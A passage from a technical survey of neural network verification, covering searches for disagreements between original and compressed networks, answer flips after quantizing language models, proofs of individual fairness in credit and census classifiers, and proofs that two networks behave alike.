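If a question has one right answer, a disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but not which one. Pei and colleagues used a majority vote to label the new inputs they added to the training data, which assumes that the majority is usually right. Comparing networks also misses any mistake that they all share.

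Disagreements are harder to find between similar networks. When the training sets of two digit classifiers differed by 10,000 of their 60,000 images, DeepXplore needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. With a difference of 100 images it needed 616, and with a difference of one image it found nothing within 1,000 steps.

### Searching compressed networks

A compressed copy of a network closely resembles the original and often provides no gradient to follow. Quantization, for example, stores the weights with fewer bits, often as 8-bit whole numbers, for which gradients are not defined. Software that runs compressed networks on phones also tends to return only the final output.

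Early searches for quantization faults used digit classifiers. *DeepEvolution* (2019) compared a 32-bit network with 16-bit versions. Most of its search methods found more disagreements than TensorFuzz, which found 8 in one test and 17 in another.

*DiffChaser* (Xie and colleagues, 2019) searches for images on which two networks disagree, using only the networks' outputs. It keeps a pool of altered copies of an image and combines and alters them further. It favors copies that leave one of the networks uncertain between classes, because even a small difference between the networks can change the answer near a decision boundary. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that this measure of uncertainty ignores how much the networks differ, and that the large pool requires thousands of runs.

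Their own tool, DFLARE, alters one image at a time, by adding noise, blurring it or changing random pixels. It stops if the networks disagree. Otherwise it gives the image a score:

score = |p₁ − p₂| / 0.001 + new

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to their respective top classes. The term "new" is 1 if no earlier image produced a similar pair of outputs, and 0 otherwise. DFLARE continues from an altered image if that image scores at least as high as the best so far. It is also more likely to choose the kinds of alteration that have raised the score most often.

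Tian and colleagues tested 21 pairs of original and compressed networks, with 500 starting images for each pair and a limit of three minutes per image. A query means running both networks once.

| Images | Pairs | DFLARE: success | DFLARE: average queries | DiffChaser: success | DiffChaser: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8 | 100% | 18–117 | 98–99.7% | 5,812–6,663 |
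| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 100% | 4–30 | 74–99.9% | 1,511–2,761 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3 | 100% | 19–34 | 12–21% | 1,702–2,030 |

Much of DFLARE's success comes from the "new" term. Without it, the average success rate fell to 83 percent, and to 39 percent for one 8-bit digit classifier. The preference for certain alterations mattered much less, since the search took only 9 percent longer when it chose them at random.

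These results show that agreement on a test set is weak evidence that two networks are equivalent. The 8-bit classifier just mentioned has the same accuracy as its original, and the two disagree on only 5 of 10,000 test images. Yet DFLARE found a disagreement from every starting image, after 117 queries on average. It does not limit the total change to an image, though, so some of the disagreements it finds may be on images that no user would submit.

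Adversarial attacks on the original network are a poor substitute for a search for inputs on which the original and compressed networks disagree. Tian and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial images for each of three digit classifiers. On average, the original and compressed versions of a classifier disagreed on only about 19 of its 10,000 images.

The effort needed to find disagreements can also help a developer choose between compressed networks. Tian and colleagues made 13 versions of one image classifier, each with a different layer pruned. All were between 86.24 and 86.37 percent accurate, but disagreements were much harder to find when the pruned layer was near the output. The researchers also trained a small add-on that corrects a compressed network's answers and removed up to 48 percent of the disagreements.

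*DiverGet* (2022) extended these searches to hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. In tests on quantized networks, it found more disagreements than DiffChaser, although DiffChaser sometimes found the first one sooner.

### Answers that flip while accuracy stays level

Disagreements also occur on ordinary inputs. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied language models before and after compression. They define a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a is the share of answers that become wrong and b the share that become right, then

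flips = a + b, and change in accuracy = b − a.

Changes in opposite directions therefore cancel out in the accuracy figure but add up in the flip rate, as *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) also explains.

Dutta and colleagues tested six ways of quantizing Llama 2 and Yi chat models on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but as many as 13.6 percent of answers flipped. Only the method that kept the weights at 8 bits and the intermediate values at 16 caused negligible flips. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics problems, two of the methods flipped between 12 and 30 percent of answers.

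Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it makes wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this with the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly, which is most likely to change an answer with a small margin, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 percent of the model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones.

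Suppose a model with those rates starts with 60 percent of its answers right. Of all its answers, 3.0 percent change from right to wrong, and another 5.3 percent change from wrong to another option. If a third of that second group land on the right option, the model gains 1.8 percent. Accuracy then falls by only 1.2 points, although 4.8 percent of answers have switched between right and wrong.

Compressed models with many flips also did worse on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation judged by GPT-4. This suggests that flips can be a sign of real damage, even though half of them may be improvements.

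Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, finds the same pattern in image classifiers. Developers use programs called converters to prepare a network for phones or servers. Rane ran five networks through four converters and compared each result with the original. None of the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision changed a single decision. The 8-bit versions of ResNet-50, tested on 7,854 images, did:

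| Converter | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two 8-bit versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 | 3.44% |
| ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 | 1.73% |
| LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 | 1.60% |
| TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 | 6.57% |

ONNX Runtime preserved accuracy best but changed more decisions than two of the alternatives. It corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones. Rane also counts about 104 decisions that changed from one wrong class to another. Dutta and colleagues' definition excludes these, which would lower the rate from 4.07 percent to about 2.8 percent.

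The last column compares two 8-bit versions that the same converter made using different samples of images. A converter runs the network on such a sample, here 256 images, to choose the scale for its whole numbers. The two versions disagreed with each other nearly as often as the first disagreed with the original network. A flip rate therefore describes one particular build, not a converter in general.

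A language model's answers can also change without compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) cites tests in which serving 64 users at once, instead of one, changed up to 3.2 percent of answers. It recommends measuring such changes first, so that a tester does not blame them on quantization.

Several recent studies try to predict flips from margins. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examines reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The study treats quantization as random noise added to the margin between two answers. If m is the original margin and σ is the typical size of the noise, then

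chance of a flip = Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50 percent at a margin of zero, 16 percent at one σ and 2 percent at two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9 percent of flips had margins below two σ. The formula fitted six related models closely but predicted too many flips in four further tests. In one of those tests, 2.68 percent of decisions flipped while accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.34 points.

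A model's scores can also shift without changing its answers. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), a 4-bit version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, changed only 265 of 9,000 yes-or-no answers, but its margins moved further than the 8-bit version's. A test of ε-equivalence could detect the shift in margins, but a test of top-1 equivalence would miss it.

Margins also help a developer choose test inputs before compressing anything. Rane selected the 200 images with the smallest margins in the original network and flagged any converted version that changed at least one decision on them. This test flagged all 40 image classifiers that changed at least 0.5 percent of decisions on the full set of images, while a test with 200 random images flagged 95 percent. For versions of a text classifier, the low-margin inputs flagged all six and random inputs flagged four. Neither test can show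 that two networks are equivalent. When a converted classifier changed none of the 7,854 decisions, Rane could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would change fewer than 0.04 percent of decisions on similar images.

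## Proofs that a network does not discriminate

Unlike a search, a proof has to cover every possible person in a region, and there are too many for a verifier to run the network on each one. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) puts the number of possible people for the German Credit dataset at over 435 trillion.

Verifiers therefore calculate with ranges. For all incomes from 0.75 to 1, the toy lender's score lies between 0.25 and 0.5 for group 0 and between 0.35 and 0.6 for group 1. Both ranges are above the threshold of 0.2, so the lender approves everyone with such an income, and this region contains no discriminatory pair.

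If a range includes the threshold, the verifier cuts the region in half and checks each half. Up to four rounds of halving divide the lender's incomes as follows.

| Incomes | Scores, group 0 | Scores, group 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | fair (denies both) |
| 0.5 to 0.5625 | 0 to 0.0625 | 0.1 to 0.1625 | fair (denies both) |
| 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.0625 to 0.125 | 0.1625 to 0.225 | undecided |
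| 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.125 to 0.1875 | 0.225 to 0.2875 | unfair (approves only group 1) |
| 0.6875 to 0.75 | 0.1875 to 0.25 | 0.2875 to 0.35 | undecided |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.6 | fair (approves both) |

The verifier has now proved that the lender is fair at 81.25 percent of incomes and unfair at 6.25 percent. The true figures are 90 and 10 percent. Each further round of halving would cut the undecided share in half.

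This is easy with one input, but with 20 inputs, halving the range of each once produces over a million pieces. Fairness verifiers differ mainly in how they limit the number of pieces and what they do inside each one.

### Tracing decisions back to the inputs

*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) presents Libra, a tool that can analyse a region of the input space even if people in it get different decisions. Only a few of the possible on-off patterns of the ReLU neurons occur within a small region. Under each pattern, the network reduces to a linear formula, so a program can calculate exactly where the decision changes.

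Libra works in four steps:

1. It calculates a range for every neuron, moving forward from the inputs. If only one decision is possible in the region, the region is fair.
2. Otherwise it counts the neurons that could be either on or off. If there are few enough, it keeps the region for exact analysis. If there are too many, it halves the region along an unprotected input and returns to step 1. It gives up on pieces that reach a minimum size.
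3. It works backward from each possible decision to find exactly which inputs in the region lead to it. Different processor cores can do this for different groups of regions at the same time.
4. It removes the protected attribute from these descriptions and checks whether they overlap. An overlap means that the same person could get either decision, depending on the protected attribute.

Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a credit network that has four neurons and two inputs, the amount requested and the applicant's age, which is the protected attribute. Both inputs are on a scale from 0 to 1. Libra may leave at most two neurons unsettled and may not cut amounts into pieces smaller than 0.25. Within these limits, it can analyse amounts up to 0.75, and it finds that the network discriminates by age for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75. It reaches no conclusion about amounts above 0.75.

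The researchers tested larger networks on Adult Census, with sex as the protected attribute. They used a 12-core computer and a time limit of 13 hours. They analysed the whole input space and also the 0.009 percent of it that represents single white blue-collar workers in private employment aged up to 53. The table gives the share of each region that Libra classified as fair or unfair.

| Hidden neurons | Whole space: share | Whole space: time | Small group: share | Small group: time |
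|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 1 h 29 min | 100% | 3 min |
| 80 | 61% | 10 h 25 min | 99.96% | 3 min |
| 320 | 24% | 9 h 42 min | 99.94% | 4 min |
| 1,280 | none | over 13 h | 99.95% | 25 min |

Urban and colleagues conclude that the size of the region matters more than the size of the network. However, for the 320-neuron network, Libra settled only pieces where the network gives everyone the same decision, so the exact backward analysis contributed nothing to the results.

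Libra also showed that fair training data does not guarantee a fair network. The researchers altered German Credit so that two people who differed only in age always had the same label. Networks trained on this data still discriminated by age on loans above €1,000, in a median of about 6.7 percent of the input space. When the researchers added age discrimination to the data, the median rose to 23.4 percent. These shares may be somewhat too high, because Libra measures a box drawn around each unfair region.

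### Removing neurons that stay off

Libra describes unfair regions but does not give an example of a person the network treats unfairly. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, looked for such examples by giving the constraint solver Z3 two copies of a network and having it search for a discriminatory pair. Z3 reached an answer for only one of 25 networks, with 30 hours allowed for each. Dividing the input space into pieces did not help by itself, because the solver still had to consider every neuron.

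Fairify therefore simplifies the network separately for each piece:

1. It cuts each attribute with many values into chunks of a fixed size. This gives 510 pieces for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Adult Census.
2. It calculates a range for each neuron within a piece and removes the neurons that are always off. It uses Z3 to check the doubtful ones individually.
3. It gives Z3 up to 100 seconds to find a discriminatory pair in the smaller network or prove that none exists.
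4. If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed off in 1,000 simulated runs and had unusually low values, and then tries again.

In the toy lender, both copies' neurons are off at incomes up to 0.4, so the solver has nothing left to do. In the Bank Marketing networks, step 2 removed between 76 and 96 percent of neurons on average. Removing them is safe because a neuron that is always off cannot affect the decision. Step 4 is riskier because a neuron that stayed off in 1,000 runs may still switch on for another person. A proof that relies on step 4 applies only to the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest developers could deploy instead of the original.

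The 25 networks had up to 300 hidden neurons. Fairify found a discriminatory pair in 19 of them within 30 minutes. With smaller pieces and an hour per network, it found pairs in three more. It did not prove any whole network fair.

In one Bank Marketing network with 18 hidden neurons, it proved 354 of the 510 pieces fair and found pairs in the other 156. But on Adult Census, it settled less than 1 percent of the pieces in every network except one, where it settled 4.6 percent.

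Biswas and Rajan included five Adult Census networks from research on Libra and acknowledge that Fairify covered less of the networks' input space than Libra did. But Libra had far more time and computing power, and Fairify found discriminatory pairs in four of the five networks. Some of these pairs are implausible, such as one in which both people are 89 years old and work 59 hours a week.

### Splitting only where it helps

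Once Fairify finds a pair of people whom the network treats unfairly in a piece of the input space, it does not divide that piece further, even if the network treats nearly everyone else in it fairly. Kim and colleagues ran Fairify on a German Credit network with nine hidden neurons. It found such pairs in 194 of the 201 pieces and proved only 3 percent of the input space fair. Their own tool, FairQuant, keeps dividing such pieces and proved 58 percent fair.

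FairQuant uses the method shown above for the toy lender, but gets tighter ranges by describing each neuron with formulas in the inputs instead of two numbers. Suppose one neuron computes x and another 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1. Adding their ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for the sum, but adding their formulas shows that the sum is always 1. Where a ReLU could be on or off, FairQuant replaces it with linear formulas that bound its output from below and above.

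To choose where to split, FairQuant estimates how strongly each unprotected input affects the output and multiplies this by the width of the input's range. It halves the range of the input with the largest product, and stops after 20 halvings. From the 15th halving on, it also tests up to ten random people in each undecided piece and stops splitting that piece if it finds a discriminatory pair.

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant and Fairify on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven new ones trained on COMPAS. Each tool had 30 minutes per network. The protected attribute was age for Bank Marketing and German Credit, sex for Adult Census, and race for COMPAS. Each attribute had two values.

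| Data set | Networks | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Fairify: proved fair | FairQuant: proved fair | FairQuant: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 16 | 18–300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit | 5 | 20 | 9–124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult Census | 12 | 13 | 10–200 | under 1% | 19–91% | 0.9 s – 8 min |
| COMPAS | 7 | 6 | 24–10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

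FairQuant found discriminatory pairs in all 32 networks, and Fairify found them in 20. Fairify took 4 to 36 minutes on nearly every network and ran out of memory on the two largest.

FairQuant checked the entire input space of a COMPAS network with 10,000 neurons in under two minutes, but that space appears to be tiny, so the result may not show that the method scales. For every COMPAS network, the reported numbers fit a space of just 625 combinations of unprotected attributes. For example, FairQuant found 17 discriminatory cases in one network and reported 2.72 percent of the space as unfair, which is exactly 17 out of 625. A short script could get the same answer without any proof technique by running the network on all 625 combinations for both racial groups.

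The Adult Census results are a better guide to what FairQuant can do. On a network with 13 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, it proved 19 percent of the input space fair in four minutes and left the rest undecided. Partial proofs are therefore feasible for networks with a few hundred neurons that take a dozen or more columns as input, but no tool in these tests proved a whole network of that size fair.

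*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses existing general verifiers to check each piece of the input space for discriminatory pairs, and splits the pieces that contain any. Kim and colleagues note that DeepGemini was tested only on networks with up to about 250 hidden neurons. When they gave α,β-CROWN, another general verifier, a product network, it found discriminatory pairs within seconds. But like Fairify, it stops at the first pair, so the result does not show how much of the input space is fair.

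### Why almost every network fails

FairQuant found a discriminatory pair in every network, which is unsurprising. A network that uses a protected attribute at all will usually have its decision boundary in a slightly different place for each group. Anyone between the two boundaries is part of a discriminatory pair.

A network that ignores the protected attribute can pass when the requirement holds all other attributes fixed. If the requirement lets other attributes differ slightly, as one of Fairify's options does, almost any classifier that gives more than one answer fails, because two similar inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary get different answers. Global robustness has the same problem.

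Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem with their confidence threshold. They measure confidence as the highest probability the network gives to any class. For a threshold κ, they require that

confidence(z) > κ implies class(z) = class(z′),

for every two people z and z′ who differ in the protected attribute and by no more than a set amount in anything else.

To check this, they build a product network and add the calculation of confidence to it. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If zᵢ is now the score for class i and n is the number of classes, the probability of class i is

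pᵢ = S(zᵢ − log Σ exp(zⱼ)), where S(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

and the sum covers all the other classes. The solver, Marabou, can handle only functions made of straight pieces. Athavale and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm with the largest of the other scores plus log(n − 1), which is never too small, and replace the curve S with 35 straight segments. The approximate confidence can be lower than the real one by up to

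(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ,

where δ is the largest error of the segments. Leaving out the small δ term, this is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. A proof must allow for the error by covering decisions whose approximate confidence is lower than κ by this amount. The method also requires an approximate confidence above 0.5, so it can't give a useful guarantee for ten classes. Athavale and colleagues say that it works for two to five.

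The tested networks had up to 50 neurons. Marabou proved a German Credit network fair at every confidence above 0.5, in 10 seconds for sex and 11 seconds for age. A COMPAS network with three classes did much worse, with violations for sex at every confidence level tested. For ethnicity, Marabou found a violation where the network's actual confidence was 0.969, and took almost three hours to prove fairness above 0.999. It is unknown whether there are violations between those two values.

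With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so the German Credit proofs cover almost every applicant. They are close to proofs of ordinary individual fairness, even though FairQuant found discriminatory pairs in all five of its German Credit networks.

However, some of these networks may pass because they hardly distinguish between people. A network that gives everyone the same answer is fair to individuals but useless. Athavale and colleagues also proved that their Adult Census network is globally robust at every confidence above 0.5. For a two-class network, this is almost as strict as a requirement that only a network with the same answer for everyone can meet. Their network is 77 percent accurate, while always predicting an income of at most $50,000 would be right about 76 percent of the time.

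### What a confidence threshold costs

A confidence threshold makes the guarantee depend on how the network scales its scores. When the toy lender's scores are converted to probabilities, its confidence is at most 0.525 for anyone in a discriminatory pair, so it passes for κ = 0.53. Multiplying both of its outputs, the score and the fixed 0.2, by 100 changes none of the decisions or discriminatory pairs, but it raises confidence within the pairs to as much as 0.99995. The rescaled lender fails even for κ = 0.999.

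Confidence is meaningful only if it is calibrated, meaning that decisions made with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. An overconfident network can be nearly certain about people close to its boundary. A proof then succeeds only if the threshold is very high, as it was for COMPAS, and the guarantee excludes everyone below it. An underconfident network can pass because it is rarely confident enough for the requirement to apply. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and regard calibration as a separate task. A developer who uses their method should report how well calibrated the network is and for what share of real applicants its confidence exceeds the threshold.

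### How many outcomes one person could get

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the outcome depends on protected attributes overall, which a discriminatory pair does not show. It creates a version of a person for every combination of protected attributes and divides the network's output, which runs from 0 to 1, into bands 0.05 wide. The measure, k, is the number of bands that the outputs for these versions fall into. A network that ignores protected attributes has k = 1 for everyone, and the highest possible value is 20.

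Their tool, HyFair, combines proof with search. It gives two copies of the network to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems that combine ordinary numbers with yes-or-no choices, in this case whether each neuron is on or off. The solver looks for the largest possible difference between the two copies' outputs. If it is at most 0.05, the network is fair by this standard. If it is larger, HyFair uses the person for whom it occurs as the starting point for a random search for higher values of k. The search sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, and it returns to the solver for new starting points.

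Akash and colleagues compared HyFair with Fairify on 20 of Fairify's networks, all trained on Adult Census or Bank Marketing. HyFair found more cases of discrimination in 17 of them. In one Adult Census network with 100 hidden neurons, HyFair found its first case in 2.7 seconds on average, while Fairify took 75.

In the same network, changing only protected attributes could put one person's output in 19 of the 20 bands, so the network could give that person almost any score. Only about four of the 2,245 cases of discrimination the search found reached 19 bands, so k is useful for deciding which of thousands of cases to examine first. Part of the spread probably comes from including age among the protected attributes, since incomes vary with age.

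HyFair also fits a decision tree to find what the worst cases have in common. For this network, one rule describes people who work between about 39 and 64 hours a week, do not have a civilian spouse and meet several other conditions. Akash and colleagues used such rules, together with retraining, to reduce the number of discriminatory cases in the search results from 2,245 to 770.

HyFair's proofs are less convincing than its searches. Akash and colleagues report certifying two Bank Marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair. Yet in their own tests, Fairify found cases of discrimination in both, and FairQuant found 5,135 in BM4 and 7,017 in BM7. The 0.05 tolerance could explain the result for BM4, where two versions of a person might get different decisions with almost equal scores. It can't explain BM7, because the cases Fairify found there had outputs in four or five bands. The solver may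 have run out of time, in which case it also returns no pair. Whatever the cause, the BM7 certificate should not count as a proof.

### What undecided regions mean

Regions that FairQuant leaves undecided are not necessarily unfair. A region can be undecided because it contains both fair and unfair treatment, because the calculated ranges are too wide, or because FairQuant stopped splitting it after finding one discriminatory pair. Stopping early has a large effect. In the Adult Census network with 128 neurons, FairQuant found 71,012 discriminatory cases but did not prove any region of the input space entirely unfair.

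Random sampling can estimate how much of the region that a proof leaves undecided is fair. Three of Fairify's networks came from Zhang and colleagues' study of ADF. For one of them, a network for Adult Census, the study found that changing sex altered the decision for 3.1 percent of randomly generated people. FairQuant proved 32 percent of this network's input space fair and left 68 percent undecided. If the two studies used the same weights and the same range of people, the sample implies that about 97 percent of the input space is fair, including nearly all of the undecided region. Unlike the proof, this estimate does not guarantee that any particular region is free of discrimination.

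Searching is also a much faster way to find a pair. At the 9.8 percent rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for race in the same network, 30 random people would usually include at least one case, while Fairify found none in an hour.

Results for the same network can still differ because the studies test slightly different properties. FairQuant proved the German Credit network from the ADF study 99.8 percent fair with respect to age, but none of Zhang and colleagues' tests found a discrimination rate below 3 percent. One likely reason is that ADF tried every value of age, whereas Kim and colleagues divided age into only two groups, so their proof does not cover differences within each group. The studies may also have used different weights or input ranges.

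FairQuant also gives every combination of attribute values equal weight, including combinations no real person could have, so the share it certifies is not a share of real applicants. Discrimination can be more common among real people than among random inputs, as Xiao and colleagues found for Adult Census. A network could therefore be provably fair in 90 percent of its input space but treat less than 90 percent of its actual applicants fairly. Kim and colleagues say that FairQuant could weight each region by how common such people are, but this requires a good model of the population.

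If an applicant falls in an undecided region, the lender can still run the network once for each value of the protected attribute and compare the decisions, which takes a fraction of a second. A proof is useful when a developer or regulator wants to know, before anyone applies, that these decisions would never differ.

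## Proofs that two networks behave alike

A proof about a network, such as a proof of fairness, applies only to that network, but developers often change a network after checking it. They may prune neurons, store the weights with fewer bits or train for longer, and any of these changes can alter decisions that the earlier proof covered. Checking that accuracy has stayed the same does not rule this out, because equally accurate networks can still disagree. Tian and colleagues compared two equally accurate digit classifiers and, from every starting image, found an input on which the two disagreed.

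A proof of equivalence can also extend results proved for one network to another. Suppose a verifier proves that a small copy's score never exceeds 0.4, and that the copy and the original are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.1. The original's score then cannot exceed 0.5. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* mentions this use for networks that take too much computation to verify repeatedly.

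Most of this work concerns the two kinds of equivalence defined in the first section. For example, *CEG4N* (2022) requires a network and its quantized version to be top-1 equivalent. *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks* (2024) uses a one-way relation instead and compares classifiers with their pruned, quantized and distilled versions. Its data include recordings of epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats.

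### Why equivalence is hard to decide

Deciding either kind of equivalence is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof for ε-equivalence, in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, starts from a problem that researchers already knew to be hard. Given a network and a list of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, does any input satisfy all the conditions? The proof turns this question into a question about two networks. The first is the given network, and the second is built as follows:

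1. For each condition a·v ≤ b, compute max(0, a·v − b + ε). The result is at most ε exactly when the condition holds.
2. Take the largest of these results and call it d.
3. Add max(0, 2ε − d) to the output of the given network.

The amount added in step 3 is at least ε exactly when d is at most ε, that is, when every condition holds. The two networks are therefore not ε-equivalent exactly when some input satisfies all the conditions. ReLU neurons can carry out all three steps without making the network much larger, so a fast test for equivalence would also solve the original problem fast.

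For example, suppose the compressed lender computes h = ReLU(x − 0.5) and the question is whether any applicant scores at least 0.3. With ε = 0.1, d is max(0, 0.4 − h). At an income of 0.7, h and d are both 0.2 and the second network adds nothing. At an income of 0.8, h is 0.3, d is 0.1 and the second network adds 0.1. The two networks are therefore not 0.1-equivalent, which means that some applicant scores at least 0.3.

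Top-1 equivalence needs a different construction, because a violation requires one class to score strictly higher than another. Teuber and colleagues first prove that the original problem is still hard when every condition uses "less than" instead of "at most". They then build two networks with two classes each. The first always predicts class 1. The second gives class 1 a score of d and class 2 a score of −d, where d is now the largest value of a·v − b over all the conditions. It predicts class 2 only if d is negative, which happens only if every condition holds.

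A violation has a short certificate, which limits how hard both problems can be. The certificate lists which ReLU neurons are on and which are off at a point where the networks disagree. With these states fixed, both networks are linear, and linear programming can find such a point quickly. Teuber and colleagues use this argument for top-1 equivalence and to repair a gap in the earlier proof for ε-equivalence.

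The pairs of networks in these proofs are artificial. A network and its pruned copy share most of their weights, and the most successful methods exploit this.

### Tracking the difference layer by layer

The compressed lender drops the 0.1g term from the original formula, so the two lenders compute

h₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5 + 0.1g) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5).

A verifier for single networks finds that h₁ lies between 0 and 0.6 and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting these ranges puts h₁ − h₂ between −0.5 and 0.6, although the true difference is never negative. As with the product network for fairness, the separate ranges don't account for both networks receiving the same income.

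Differential verification calculates a range for the difference itself. Before the ReLU, the two formulas differ by 0.1g, which lies between 0 and 0.1. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart, so h₁ − h₂ also lies between 0 and 0.1. This is the exact range, and it proves ε-equivalence for every ε above 0.1.

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) introduced this method in *ReluDiff* for pairs of networks with the same structure. They illustrate the need for it with a test that should be trivial: proving that a network is equivalent to itself. They joined two identical networks into one and gave the result to existing verifiers. ReluDiff proved the equivalence in less than a second, whereas ReluVal timed out after several hours and DeepPoly could not have proved it in any amount of time.

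ReluDiff pairs each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same position in the other. It moves through both networks together, one layer at a time.

- **Weighted sums.** If the paired neurons have values a and b, and the next layer multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, then

  w₁a − w₂b = w₁(a − b) + (w₁ − w₂)b.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the difference between the weights. Suppose the original lender multiplies its score by 2.1 and the copy rounds this weight to 2. The new difference lies between 0 and 2.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.26. Calculating each network's range separately would put the difference between −1 and 1.26.
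- **ReLU.** Each neuron in a pair may be always on, always off or undecided, which gives nine cases. If both are always on, the difference stays the same, and if both are always off, it becomes zero. In the lender example, both neurons are undecided but the original's input is never smaller than the copy's, so the difference stays between zero and its previous maximum.

If the range at the output is too wide to prove equivalence, ReluDiff checks some sample inputs for a counterexample. It then halves the range of one input and repeats the analysis on each half. An input that affects both networks strongly but equally is not worth splitting, so ReluDiff chooses the input by estimating how differently the two networks respond to each one and multiplying this by the width of that input's range.

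Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 842 properties of networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and human activity recognition. It proved 745 of them, and none of the other tools proved more than 413.

### Keeping more information about the difference

ReluDiff often has to replace a formula with two fixed numbers, a lower and an upper bound. For the lender, the bounds show that the difference is between 0 and 0.1, but not that it depends on g or that the two networks give identical outputs for everyone in group 0. These errors grow in later layers.

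*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tightens the bounds on the difference between two networks in two ways. First, it bounds the difference after a ReLU with sloping planes instead of flat ones, which for the lender could mean an upper limit of 0.1g instead of 0.1. Second, it sometimes gives the difference at an undecided pair of neurons its own variable, so that the terms can partly cancel if a later layer adds this difference in one place and subtracts it in another. Each new variable takes extra computation, so NeuroDiff creates them only for pairs where they are expected to help.

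Paulsen and colleagues demonstrate the effect using a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, and a copy of that network with every weight rounded to a whole number.

| Method | Range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately and subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping planes | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping planes and a new variable | −1.65 to 1.18 |

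In tests on 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times as accurate.

These methods work best when the two networks' weights are nearly the same. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* compares ReluDiff's performance on two kinds of copies of ACAS Xu networks. The first kind differed from the originals only in storing the weights less precisely, which changed them by about 0.00009 on average. ReluDiff proved equivalence quickly for these copies. For the second kind, retraining had changed the weights by about 0.48 on average. ReluDiff was much slower on these, and it ran out of time when ε was small.

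The same paper offers an alternative called NNEquiv, which does not compare weights and also works for networks with different structures. NNEquiv pushes a whole set of inputs through the first network and splits the set wherever a ReLU could be on or off. It then sends each piece through the second network and compares the outputs. NNEquiv proved equivalence for all nine pairs in the main test, while MILPEquiv, an older tool based on mixed-integer programming, ran out of time on three. NNEquiv also found disagreements in 890 of 900 attempts, compared with 305 for MILPEquiv.

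### Differential zonotopes

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, combines difference tracking with a way of describing sets called a zonotope. A zonotope describes each quantity as a center plus a weighted sum of shared variables,

c + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ,

where every e can take any value from −1 to 1. The range of the quantity is c plus or minus the sum of the absolute weights. Quantities that use the same e are linked, which two separate ranges cannot express.

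In the lender example, income is x = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and group is g = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Before the ReLU, the original computes 0.05 + 0.5e₁ + 0.05e₂ and the copy computes 0.5e₁. Their difference is 0.05 + 0.05e₂, which lies between 0 and 0.1. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, because a weighted sum of such expressions is another expression of the same kind.

ReLU does cause a loss. If a quantity z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then ReLU(z) lies between two parallel lines,

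λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u / (u − l).

A zonotope represents the gap between the lines with a new variable. For the copy, l is −0.5 and u is 0.5, so the result is 0.125 + 0.25e₁ + 0.125e₃. The original's result is similar, with its own new variable, e₄. Because e₃ and e₄ are unrelated, subtracting one result from the other adds the two errors. The difference then seems to lie between −0.27 and 0.35.

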